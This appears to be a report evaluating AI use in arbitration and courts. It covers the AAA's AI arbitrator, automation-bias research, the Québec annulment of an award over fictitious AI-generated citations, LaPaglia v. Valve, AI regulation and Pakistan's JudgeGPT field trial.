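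### Accuracy and "human parity"

According to AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides that Didia presented in February, the AAA evaluated its AI against completed cases before launch and now monitors the edits that arbitrators make. The benchmark is "human parity" rather than theoretical perfection. The slides give no results, and the rules, product page and release notes contain no accuracy rate, rate of agreement with human arbitrators, bias test result or count of decided cases. The July release notes mention duplicate emails that parties may receive after a final award, which suggests that the system had issued some awards by then, though the AAA's own testers could have found the fault. The AAA also offers a technical overview, and a party thinking of opting in should check it for those four figures and ask the AAA for any that are missing.

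Human parity is a sensible benchmark, but measuring it requires knowing how often two human arbitrators agree on the same file, which arbitration institutions have little reason to record. Suppose the AI's award comes within 10% of the original arbitrator's in 68 of 100 old cases. If a second human arbitrator, given the same documents, comes that close in 70, the AI does about as well as a colleague would. If the second human comes that close in 90, the AI is clearly worse. The developers must also keep the test cases out of the training material, because a model can score well on awards it has memorised.

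A model that matches past arbitrators' decisions also reproduces any biases in them. For example, if arbitrators have tended to trust a contractor's daily log over an owner's recollection, even when the log was unreliable, a model that does the same will be scored as accurate. Akin Gump reports that the AAA says it detected and corrected biases, but gives no data on which ones or by how much. A party who suspects such a bias will struggle to raise it after the award. Best Lawyers notes that the very narrow grounds for overturning an award seem ill-suited to challenging a model's training data.

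The AAA could easily run the paired test on its own system. It should test both the AI's drafts and the awards that arbitrators sign, because the arbitrators' review might remove a bias or add one.

Outside researchers may also be able to test the AI arbitrator through the Resolution Simulator, which the AAA launched in March 2026 and which produces a simulated decision from one party's papers. According to the AAA's *American Arbitration Association® Announces Resolution Simulator, Powered by the AI Arbitrator* (2026), it uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator. A researcher could in principle submit an invented dispute, submit it again with the parties' names swapped, and rerun both versions unchanged to measure how much the decisions vary by chance. This would test the AI's part of the process under somewhat artificial conditions, because the simulator uses only one side's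 papers and no human reviews its decision.

A party can also use the simulator to rehearse. The builder could submit three versions of his statement and file whichever wins. The AAA presents the simulator as an aid to planning and settlement, and the café owner can use it too. But if only one of them does, that party may learn which phrasing is more likely to win, an advantage unrelated to who cracked the worktop.

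### What the parties can and cannot catch

Letting the parties check the AI's summaries works well against plain misstatements. If the AI writes that the job ran five days late when it ran five weeks late, the owner will notice. This improves on ordinary arbitration, where a party may not learn that the arbitrator misread its case until the award arrives. For this reason, Quinn Emanuel suggests that the process may be more transparent than a typical AAA arbitration.

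The check is much weaker against a slanted analysis. Suppose the summary correctly states that the job ran five weeks late and that the owner changed the plans twice, and both sides approve it. The AI then treats the two changes as excusing the entire delay, although the emails show that the second affected only the colour of the cupboard doors. That step in the reasoning cost the owner money, but she never sees it, so she can't point to the email that refutes it.

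The AAA could fairly reply that parties in an ordinary arbitration don't see the arbitrator's drafts either, and that these parties agreed to the AI's role. But the comparison with a private draft is imperfect, because if a human arbitrator obtained the same analysis from an outside expert, the Model Law would require the arbitrator to show it to the parties. Disclosing the AI's analysis would let the owner produce her email, but it would add another round of argument and use up some of the time saved.

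Ordinary software faults can also weaken the procedure. According to the July release notes, the AAA fixed one fault that let arbitrators move on to the award amounts before giving the required feedback on the key issues, and another that let the system use an incomplete analysis to determine the award. Four faults remained open: the duplicate emails, an analysis of the key issues that may fail to appear, a case summary that may fail to appear, and a page that may wrongly indicate that the claimant never filed a position statement. The AAA asks users who encounter any of the last three to contact it so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything. The notes don't show whether any of these faults affected a real case. The AAA deserves credit for publishing them, because outsiders wouldn't otherwise know where the review process had failed.

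### Will the arbitrator correct the draft?

Only the arbitrator can catch a mistake in the analysis or the draft award. The arbitrator has little time to do so, because the award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. The pay is also modest. At an illustrative $400 an hour, the whole $2,500 would cover just over six hours, and the AAA takes its administrative fee from the same sum. The platform also gives arbitrators an AI assistant that answers questions about the documents. An arbitrator who asks the assistant about an exhibit without opening it is using one AI tool to check another, and both may miss the same errors.

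Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when their own judgement or other evidence should have led them to reject it. The most relevant experiments come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

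The AAA trains its arbitrators to review AI-generated analyses, but this training may help less than hoped. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the other half.

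In contrast, Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, randomly varied whether a judge in a Wisconsin county saw a computer-generated risk assessment for people who had been arrested, and found that seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. But a judge can easily ignore a risk score, whereas an arbitrator who disagrees with a draft award has to write a replacement for its decision and reasons. Arbitrators reviewing drafts therefore seem more likely to behave like the doctors than like the judge, though only an experiment with arbitrators could settle it.

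A Canadian court has set aside an arbitration award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious mistake, such as an invented citation.

### The planted-error test

An institution can measure reviewers by planting errors in drafts and counting how many they correct. It should use closed or invented cases, so that no real party receives an award containing a planted error. Some errors should be mechanical, such as a delay payment calculated for 53 days when the contract supports 35. Others should involve judgement, like the email about the cupboard doors. A reviewer may be good at arithmetic and poor at spotting slant, so the institution should report results for the two kinds of error separately.

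If reviewers corrected 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate would be 70%, but with so few errors the 95% interval would run from roughly 48% to 85%. Reviewers could be missing about half of all errors, or catching enough to make the review a serious safeguard. If they corrected 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63–76%, provided that the errors were spread over many reviewers, since testing one careful arbitrator would show little about the rest of the roster.

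The institution also has to include drafts with no planted errors, because otherwise a reviewer who rewrites everything would get a perfect score. The reviewers shouldn't know which drafts are tests, because people read more carefully when they expect planted errors. Even a well-disguised test may overstate how well reviewers catch errors if it contains many more errors than real drafts do, because finding mistakes keeps them alert.

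The AAA plans to monitor its arbitrators' edits, which makes the catch rate especially useful, because the number of edits alone doesn't show how many errors got through. Suppose arbitrators correct real errors in 35 of every 1,000 drafts. If they catch 70% of errors, the AI made 50 and 15 got through. If they catch only 10%, the same number of edits means the AI made 350 and 315 got through. Given the uncertainty in the 20-error test's result, the number that got through could be anywhere from about 6 to 38.

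The AAA responds to doubts about its reviewers by saying that human arbitrators working alone also make mistakes. Didia says they get tired, have biases and work under time pressure, while the AI reads every line and checks whether the analysis is consistent. She argues that a well-governed combination of the two can be more efficient and fairer, and says the AAA designs its screens to keep reviewers from missing critical details. In a June 2026 article, the AAA added that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the award.

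An arbitrator can be responsible for a decision without having read the exhibits, but Didia's comparison with unaided humans is a good one. The AAA should test it by giving the same files to another group of arbitrators without AI drafts. If reviewers with drafts make fewer mistakes overall than arbitrators working alone, the system improves decisions even though some planted errors get through. The Wisconsin study made this kind of comparison, with and without the machine's advice.

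### Arbitration without a human

A private service called Arbitrus goes further and offers decisions without a human arbitrator. The main account of it is *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025), a paper by its makers. Because they are selling the product, their account is weak evidence of how well it works.

Awards issued without human approval may be difficult to enforce. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that their enforceability under the Federal Arbitration Act is questionable. Abroad, the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards, applies to awards "made by arbitrators". The law firm Akin Gump warns that a losing party might use that wording to challenge even an award from the AAA's system. The argument would be much stronger if no human took part.

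If a US court accepted such an award as valid, a mistake in it would be as hard to challenge as a human arbitrator's. David Horton, of the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award.

A fully automated arbitrator is simpler to evaluate, because its output is the award and an auditor can rerun it thousands of times without waiting for a reviewer. But every error reaches the parties. How much worse the results are without a reviewer depends on how good the reviewer would have been. In the example with a 70% catch rate, removing the reviewer raises the number of faulty awards from 15 to 50 in every 1,000. With a 10% catch rate, the number rises from 315 to 350, and the parties would have been paying for a human review that protected very few of them.

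## The Québec award annulled because its reasons came from AI

A Canadian court set aside an arbitral award because the human arbitrator the parties had chosen relied too heavily on AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* calls the ruling the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The case is useful to an evaluator because the judge had to work out who had done the reasoning in a finished text, and his main evidence was the authorities cited in five footnotes.

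### A claim for empty beds

Centre de Santé Osman runs a residence for adults who need care. A Montréal health authority, now part of the provincial body Santé Québec, refers people to it and pays for their accommodation. Osman's August 2019 contracts with the authority incorporated a national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, which represents such residences. According to the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Osman wanted about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars for the period before its first resident arrived, when it had beds available and the authority paid nothing.

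The national agreement gave a residence 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement, and only the written consent of the authority and ARIHQ could extend the deadline. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021, and ARIHQ sent its notice almost three years later, on 1 August 2024. Under the agreement, if a dispute reached arbitration, the two sides would pick one arbitrator from a list of ten names.

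The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 on whether the claim was too late. Osman and ARIHQ argued that the 90-day limit was void, since Québec's Civil Code sets a three-year limitation period for breach of contract and forbids parties to agree on a different one. On 8 August Jeanniot dismissed the claim. His award treated the deadline as a negotiated condition, separate from any limitation period, and cited authorities to show that Québec's courts accept such conditions.

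None of those authorities existed. Nobody could find the article that the award attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand. The reference numbers of three court decisions led to unrelated cases. SOQUIJ, Québec's legal information service, confirmed that the arbitral award cited under the name of the CHU Ste-Justine did not exist. A real decision with a similar number involved a 30-day deadline, but a statute had set it, and Jeanniot wanted an example of a deadline set by contract. He had relied on no other case or article. The remaining citations in Jeanniot's award appeared only in its summary of the parties' arguments.

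### Why a mistake of law would not have been enough

Osman and ARIHQ applied to annul the award in November 2025, and Justice Martin Sheehan ruled on 22 April 2026. They repeated their argument about the limitation period, saying that the award violated public policy. Sheehan rejected this argument because Québec courts, like courts applying the Model Law, can't review the merits of an award. A surprising or legally doubtful decision therefore stands, even if it misreads a mandatory rule.

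He also thought the result was compatible with Québec law. The province's Court of Appeal had already enforced a construction contract that gave the contractor 120 days to send notice of a claim, holding that the clause did not conflict with the Civil Code. Jeanniot could therefore have cited a real authority for roughly what he decided, but he relied on five fictitious ones.

The other argument succeeded. Québec's Code of Civil Procedure lets a court annul an award if the arbitration did not follow the applicable procedure. The health authority pointed out that using AI isn't on the list of grounds for annulment, and Sheehan accepted this. He therefore had to connect the false citations to the procedure the parties had agreed on.

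Sheehan reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator from a list of ten are entitled to that person's own decision and reasons. Writing reasons is part of deciding, because a judge who tries to justify a first impression often discovers that it is wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. Sheehan concluded from these duties, and from the need for public confidence in arbitration, that the chosen arbitrator must draft the decision personally. Clerks, researchers and translators may help as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the text.

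Since every legal authority cited was fictitious, Sheehan found it more likely than not that Jeanniot had delegated his decision-making power and given up his role of checking the result. That broke the agreed procedure. A trivial breach would not justify annulment, but Sheehan considered this one serious because the false authorities were central to the reasoning. A party could reasonably believe that a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Sheehan set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

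The invented authorities therefore mattered as evidence of who had done the reasoning. If Jeanniot had read five real cases and misunderstood all of them, the award would probably have stood, because the parties would still have had the judgement of the arbitrator they chose. Osman and ARIHQ had also claimed that their right to be heard was violated, but withdrew that claim at the hearing. Sheehan still relied on the idea, invoking the maxim that whoever decides must hear. Half a day of oral argument is of little use to a party if the reasons come from something that didn't hear it.

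### How much the footnotes prove

Jeanniot has given a different account. According to Mayer Brown, he told *Global Arbitration Review* that he wrote the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He said he only afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. The judgment doesn't discuss this explanation.

False citations may be weak evidence that an arbitrator delegated the judgement to AI, because an arbitrator who lets a model write the reasons and one who only lets it add citations to finished reasons can produce the same false citations. Suppose, for illustration, that the two practices are equally common and produce fictitious authorities equally often. Finding five of them then makes it nearly certain that the arbitrator used AI without checking its output, but the probability that AI did the reasoning is still 50%, just short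 of the "more likely than not" that a civil court needs. Gowling WLG, a law firm, takes the stronger view that a complete absence of sound authorities showed full delegation.

Sheehan's remarks about writing reasons support a narrower ruling that seems easier to defend. An arbitrator who looks up a case may discover that a conclusion is wrong. By his own account, Jeanniot skipped this step, so the parties lost some of the deliberation they were owed, even if all the reasoning was his. But this was a breach of the duty to check the AI's output, which an arbitrator can commit without handing the decision to anyone.

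The finding that the breach probably affected the outcome is also open to question. A careful arbitrator might have found the 120-day case and still dismissed the claim, with better citations. But the judgment records an argument that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, so dismissal wasn't inevitable. An English court would have to address this uncertainty because, according to Mayer Brown, the challenger must show that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. Osman might have met that test, but it would have been harder than winning in Québec.

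### Sound citations and a machine's reasons

If the tool had cited the 120-day case correctly and written the rest of the reasons itself, the award would be just as defective under Sheehan's principle, because the parties still wouldn't have the reasoning of the person they chose. In practice, though, the award would almost certainly have survived, because every citation would have checked out.

Even with proof of how the text was written, the outcome would depend on what the arbitrator did. Sheehan wrote that not every award with wrong references or AI drafting should be annulled. His examples of exceptions were minimal use of AI and use on a less significant issue. An arbitrator who reached a decision, had a model write it up and then checked each step against the file could plausibly claim to have remained responsible, but an arbitrator who asked the model which side should win and signed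 the answer could not.

Checking citations thus detects careless use of AI well but delegation poorly. When all the authorities in an award are fictitious, suspicion will rarely fall on an innocent arbitrator. But the check misses arbitrators whose tools cite real cases, and as tools improve at citing, arbitrators will be able to delegate more while leaving less evidence.

The health authority argued that the court needed an expert to conclude that AI was involved or that the cases were fictitious. Sheehan disagreed, since anyone could look up the references. If an award contained no false references, proving delegation would take other evidence, such as the arbitrator's prompts, the tool's logs, earlier drafts or an admission. Deliberations are secret, which helped Sheehan justify the ban on delegation but would also make most of this evidence hard for a party to get.

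Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI. An institution could require this record and keep it sealed unless a court asked for it. The record would show whether the arbitrator had formed a view before consulting the model, which the five footnotes did not show.

Parties who opt in to the AAA's AI arbitrator have consented to an AI draft with human review, so an award drafted by AI follows the agreed procedure. An arbitrator who signs the draft without reading it violates that procedure. The losing party could then make much the same argument as Osman, but would have even less chance of proving it, because the use of AI would no longer be suspicious.

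The same argument could be used in other countries. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, compares the Québec ground to Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention, which lets a court refuse to enforce a foreign award if the arbitration did not follow the agreed procedure. Mayer Brown thinks a challenge would be stronger in France, where only a natural person can serve as an arbitrator. US courts may be less receptive. David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he had doubts about relying on an invented citation alone.

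### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

The best-known American attempt to annul an award over an arbitrator's alleged use of AI began a year before the Québec ruling. John LaPaglia claimed that Valve had overcharged him for computer games by abusing the market power of its online shop, Steam. An AAA arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard the claim together with those of 22 other customers and rejected all of them on 7 January 2025. That April, LaPaglia's lawyer filed *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025), asking a federal court in California to annul the award. Two of the grounds were conventional, that Saydah had combined the claims without LaPaglia's consent and that he had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share. The third was that Saydah had outsourced his role to AI.

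The evidence for that was circumstantial. According to the petition, Saydah said during a break that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. He also mentioned he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. He issued his 29-page award on the day he was due to leave, 15 days after the last brief, with Christmas and New Year in between. It contained factual statements that had no source and, the petition alleged, appeared nowhere in the record. A law clerk also asked ChatGPT whether a human had written one of the paragraphs, and it replied that the style suggested AI.

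The petition's main example of a hallucination was a sentence about horror elements on the gaming platform Roblox, which the petition described as a children's game with none. This is weak evidence, because Roblox's users have built many horror games on the platform. A better clue was the award's statement that Sony and Microsoft had partnered on cloud gaming "just last year". The companies announced that partnership in May 2019, so the sentence was more than five years out of date. A model repeating old training text could make that mistake, but so could a person copying from an old article.

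ChatGPT's answer is very weak evidence unless we know how often it also attributes human writing to AI. The clerk could have tested it on passages from awards that Saydah signed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, if any were available. If it had attributed those to AI too, its answer about the Roblox paragraph would have been no evidence at all. Valve replied that this paragraph was the only purported evidence. It also said that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration for fabricated citations, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) traces the quotation to an annotation printed with the case.

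The complaint about unsourced facts didn't depend on whether Saydah used AI. If he relied on material that neither side had submitted or could answer, the hearing may have been flawed whether he got it from a chatbot, a magazine or his own memory.

No court has decided whether Saydah used AI on the award or whether it would matter. In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The petition raised no question of federal law, and without one, a dispute between citizens of different states must involve more than $75,000 to reach a federal court. LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages, and the award gave him nothing. Valve told the court that a Washington state court had already confirmed the award that June. Consumer claims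 are often this small, so the people most likely to end up in cheap, automated arbitration may also have the most trouble getting a federal judge to examine it.

### What the rules require

Professional bodies were writing rules for such cases before either court ruled. The London-based Chartered Institute of Arbitrators published its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* in 2025. Under the guideline, arbitrators may use AI, but they should not give up their decision-making power to it, and they should verify its output and take responsibility for the whole award. It also encourages them to consult the parties before using a tool. According to Bloomberg Government's summary, the AAA's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent human judgement, verify outputs against trusted sources and disclose the tool to the parties.

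Even by his own account, Jeanniot's use of AI falls short of both documents on verification. But neither document requires any measurement. An arbitrator complies by behaving well, and the parties learn of a failure only if something goes visibly wrong. Verification would be easy to measure. Before an award goes out, a clerk could open every citation and record how many lead to a real source that supports the point, which for the Québec award would have been zero out of five.

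California has gone beyond guidance with Senate Bill 574, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Like most California laws, it should take effect the following January. According to the official digest reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), the law bars arbitrators from delegating "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI, and from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties beforehand. On its face this is stricter than the Québec ruling, which left room for minor uses, and the digest mentions no exception for parties who consent. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded from an earlier draft that California arbitrations could not use the AAA's AI arbitrator, which may explain the AAA's restriction there.

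Someone still has to prove that an arbitrator broke the Californian prohibition. ComplexDiscovery noted that the August version of the bill did not specify what would happen to an award made in breach of it. The disclosure duty may be more useful, because a party who learns of the AI's contribution in time can respond to it, while Osman could only go to court afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these instruments that requires measurement. The uses of AI it classes as high-risk include systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and systems "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Under a recital, the second group counts when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as an arbitral award plainly does. Software that only sorts exhibits would probably fall outside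 the category, since the Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks.

Addleshaw Goddard report that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 require human involvement in high-risk systems, but adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification. The AAA's AI arbitrator would therefore probably be high-risk if the AAA offered it in the EU, although the draft isn't binding.

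These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply to AI in dispute resolution from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

From then on, the developer of such a system will have to test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance, examine its data for possible biases and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Publishing an accuracy figure would be a significant change for a product like the AAA's. The Omnibus also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An auditor can test for bias by swapping invented names, which requires no personal data, but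 comparing how real parties of different ethnic origins fare requires knowing their origins.

The Act leaves the most important choices to the developer. It sets no minimum accuracy or maximum flip rate for an AI arbitrator. For this category, the developer normally carries out its own conformity assessment, without an outside body. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee and override the system and remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, but it doesn't require anyone to count how many of the system's errors they catch.

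## Pakistan's trial of an AI assistant for 1,559 judges

The AAA hasn't published a controlled test of how its AI affects decisions, but Pakistan's judiciary has let researchers run such a test on its judges. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a field experiment with JudgeGPT, an AI assistant they developed with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. The experiment involved 1,559 trial judges in 118 districts, about half of all trial judges in Pakistan.

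Pakistan's courts had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024, mostly in the trial courts, and the country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Some judges had already used ChatGPT. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* (2026) cites its use in 2023 in a Punjab injunction case and a juvenile bail matter.

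### What the judges received

JudgeGPT is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. One judge asked it whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a new family suit. To answer a question like this, the software picks search terms and looks through 128,292 Pakistani rulings and 943 statutes, which the researchers cut into passages of roughly 750 words. It adds the ten best-matching passages to the question, and the model writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases it has been given.

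This makes invented citations less likely and easier to catch. But the search matches keywords, so it can miss a leading ruling that uses different words, and the model can still misdescribe a real ruling. In a ruling of its own, Pakistan's Supreme Court advised judges to "trust but verify", citing a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its legal outputs, according to Nukta's *Use of AI in courts*. 24 News HD's *Artificial intelligence can’t substitute judge’s decision-making* names the ruling's author as Justice Mansoor Ali Shah, whom the researchers thank for supporting JudgeGPT's development. The trial was a good opportunity to measure JudgeGPT's own error rate, but the researchers report none, as Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, points out.

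The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive JudgeGPT and six evening classes on using it, including how to check its citations. Another 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 got only the general course. Giving this last group a course was sensible, because otherwise any difference might have come from the attention, the certificate or the chance of a trip to Zurich that the researchers offered to the most engaged participants.

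### How much the judges used it

Surveys and chat logs cover the judges individually. Judges with specific training sent an average of 212 prompts (95% interval 185 to 238), while those with general training sent 25 (7 to 44). This is an eightfold difference, but most of the specifically trained judges had the tool for longer. Forty weeks after getting access, the specifically trained judges had sent just over 200 prompts each and the others just under 50, the fourfold difference the paper reports. Some of the extra use was homework, because the specific course set assignments that required AI.

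Use of JudgeGPT has since fallen sharply, from 692 of 1,326 registered users logging in at least once in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 in May 2026. Some judges may have moved to newer commercial chatbots. In the follow-up survey, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI at least weekly. Specific training raised that share by 13 percentage points (3 to 23). Because much of the control group used AI, comparisons between individual judges partly measure JudgeGPT against other AI tools.

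A language model also sorted the judges' conversations by purpose. In more than half, judges sought information about the law. In just under a fifth, they handed over a substantial part of the decision by asking the assistant who should win, or by having it write the reasons with little guidance. If that share held for all 135,021 conversations up to May 2026, judges did this roughly 25,000 times. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked what the "fate of case" should be. Under the reasoning of the Québec ruling, an arbitrator who did the same and adopted the answer would risk having the award set aside.

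### From individual judges to whole districts

Pakistan's official statistics count resolved cases by district, so the researchers could not look up how many cases each judge had closed. For each district, they calculated the share of judges who got JudgeGPT and specific training in March 2024. A district with 20 judges, four of whom were in this first group, has a share of 0.20, which is also the median. The researchers then tested whether districts with larger shares improved more in 2024, compared with their own results for 2021 to 2023. Their equation is, in essence:

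cases resolved = district's usual level + national change that year + *β* × share × (1 in 2024, 0 before) + adjustments for staffing

The estimate of *β* is 9,239, the predicted number of extra cases a district would resolve each year if all its judges had the tool. If 20% of them had it, the predicted increase would be 1,848 cases, or 6.3% of the 29,200 that an average district resolves. A few huge districts inflate that average. In the median district, which resolves 11,731 cases, 1,848 more would be a 16% increase.

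This estimate excludes the control group because its course began in February 2025, after the court data end. It relies instead on random assignment from an earlier lottery. According to the trial's analysis plan, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in February 2024. The researchers drew 487 to start first and scheduled the other 492 for September.

A district's share therefore depends on luck and on how many of its judges volunteered. If eight of the 20 judges in one district volunteer and four win the lottery, while nobody volunteers in another district of the same size, the difference in their shares comes entirely from volunteering. Courts with enthusiastic judges may have been speeding up anyway. It would be safer to compare districts with the same number of volunteers but different lottery results. The paper doesn't report that comparison, although it does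 find that districts with high and low shares looked similar before the trial.

These are the main results on output, quality and bias, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Measure | Baseline | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved per district per year, at a share of 0.20 | 29,200 | +1,848 | +1,610 to +2,080 |
| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, at a share of 0.20 | 19.4 | −0.17 | −0.36 to +0.02 |
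| How often a model preferred the judge's later ruling | 42% | +17 points | −0.3 to +34 points |
| Gender bias in language (0 to 3) | 0.26 | +0.01 | −0.14 to +0.16 |
| Pro-Muslim bias in language (0 to 3) | 0.42 | −0.03 | −0.20 to +0.14 |

### Reasons to doubt the 6.3%

The interval for cases resolved looks too narrow. The paper's summary statistics give the share of judges treated a median of 0.20 but a standard deviation of 4.9 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't exceed 1. The error could be limited to that table, but the standard errors suggest that the impossible values were used in the estimate.

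The textbook standard error for a comparison like this is roughly:

unexplained variation ÷ (spread of the shares × √(118 × ¾))

There are 118 districts, and the ¾ reflects one treated year out of four. The unexplained variation is about 17,000 cases per district per year. The standard error of *β* should therefore be about 9,000 if the shares have a standard deviation of 0.20, as the paper's text says, or about 370 if they have a standard deviation of 4.9. The paper reports 600. Its method allows for districts that vary by different amounts, so its standard error needn't match the formula exactly, but a fifteenfold difference from 9,000 would be very surprising.

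If the standard error really were 9,000, the interval for the 1,848 extra cases would run from about −1,700 to +5,400, and the trial would not show whether JudgeGPT increased output. The appeals estimate has the same problem. The increase in resolved cases held up in several checks by Mehmood and colleagues, such as leaving out one region at a time and reshuffling the treatment, but those checks wouldn't necessarily reveal a fault in the shares. The researchers could settle the question by repeating the analysis with every share between 0 and 1.

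The chat logs are a separate reason to doubt the estimate, which the paper converts into 38.5 extra resolved cases a month for each trained judge, an increase of a third. From March to August 2024, when almost all the accounts belonged to the first group, the average user typed about 27 prompts a month in about ten conversations. Each prompt would have had to produce more than one extra resolved case. An effect that large is hard to believe, even though a judge might reuse one good template for dozens of routine orders.

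JudgeGPT costs about $78 a year per active user to run, and a judge earns about $12,300, so an increase in output of less than 1%, much smaller than the estimated gain, would cover the running costs. The researchers' figure of $38.50 saved for every dollar spent is based on the full estimated gain and excludes the cost of the staff who build and maintain the system.

### What closed cases and appeals can show

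Even a reliable increase in resolved cases would show only that judges closed cases faster. Speed matters to fairness, because someone who waits years to recover a field or a debt has been badly served even if the judgment is right. But a judge can also close more cases by dismissing them when a party misses a hearing. The researchers' total doesn't separate contested judgments from withdrawals and dismissals. eBay's count of resolved disputes similarly included buyers who gave up.

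They therefore looked at appeals, reasoning that parties would challenge hasty decisions more often. The appeal rate fell by less than 1% of its average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.08). If the standard error is too small here as well, the data could be compatible with a rise of about 15%.

A more serious problem with judging a court by its appeal rate is that an appeal takes money, time and some knowledge of the law. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, half of them against people who can afford a lawyer and half against people who can't. If 40% of the first group appeal and 4% of the second, these errors lead to 11 appeals. Now suppose an AI assistant raises the number of errors to 60, with 10 against people who can afford a lawyer and 50 against people who can't. The number of appeals falls to six, even though the court has become less accurate and less impartial.

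Salahuddin Ahmed, a barrister in Karachi, told Geo News' *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments* (2026) that he had challenged a ruling after he looked up its precedents and found that none existed. A litigant without a lawyer would probably not have checked them. This is one lawyer's account, and he didn't say which AI tool the judge had used.

The study also covers only appeals heard within the district courts. The researchers don't yet have data on appeals to the High Courts or on how many decisions were reversed, because those cases take years. Reversals would be better evidence, since they mean another judge examined the decision and found it wrong, but they would still cover only the cases that somebody appealed.

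### A model grades the rulings

The researchers also collected about 4,000 rulings that judges had submitted for their courses. For each judge, they had GPT-5-mini compare rulings from before and after the training, without labels showing which was which. It rated the later ruling better 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and specific training, and 42% for the control group. If nothing had changed, the figure should be about 50%, apart from ties. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from the control group's later rulings being rated worse than its earlier ones, which is odd. The estimate covers 259 judges, and the effect was not statistically significant in a more robust test in the paper (p = 0.19).

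Two Pakistani lawyers checked the grading on 90 pairs of rulings. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, which suggests that the model graded legal writing about as a lawyer would. But the lawyers and the model had only the rulings, without the evidence or the parties' arguments. A clear, well-organised ruling that misstated a witness's testimony could have scored well. The Québec award might also have scored well if the graders hadn't looked up its citations.

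The researchers could easily have checked a random sample of citations, because they already counted the references in each ruling and had a large database of Pakistani case law. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University, told IEEE Spectrum that the judges were clearly getting through more cases, but it was much less clear whether the quality of justice had improved.

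### Biased language and biased results

To test for bias, the study had GPT-5-mini score 4,252 rulings from 0 to 3, separately for reasoning hostile to women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. Neither score changed detectably, but the interval for the gender score includes an increase of 0.16 from a baseline of 0.26, so a substantial worsening is possible.

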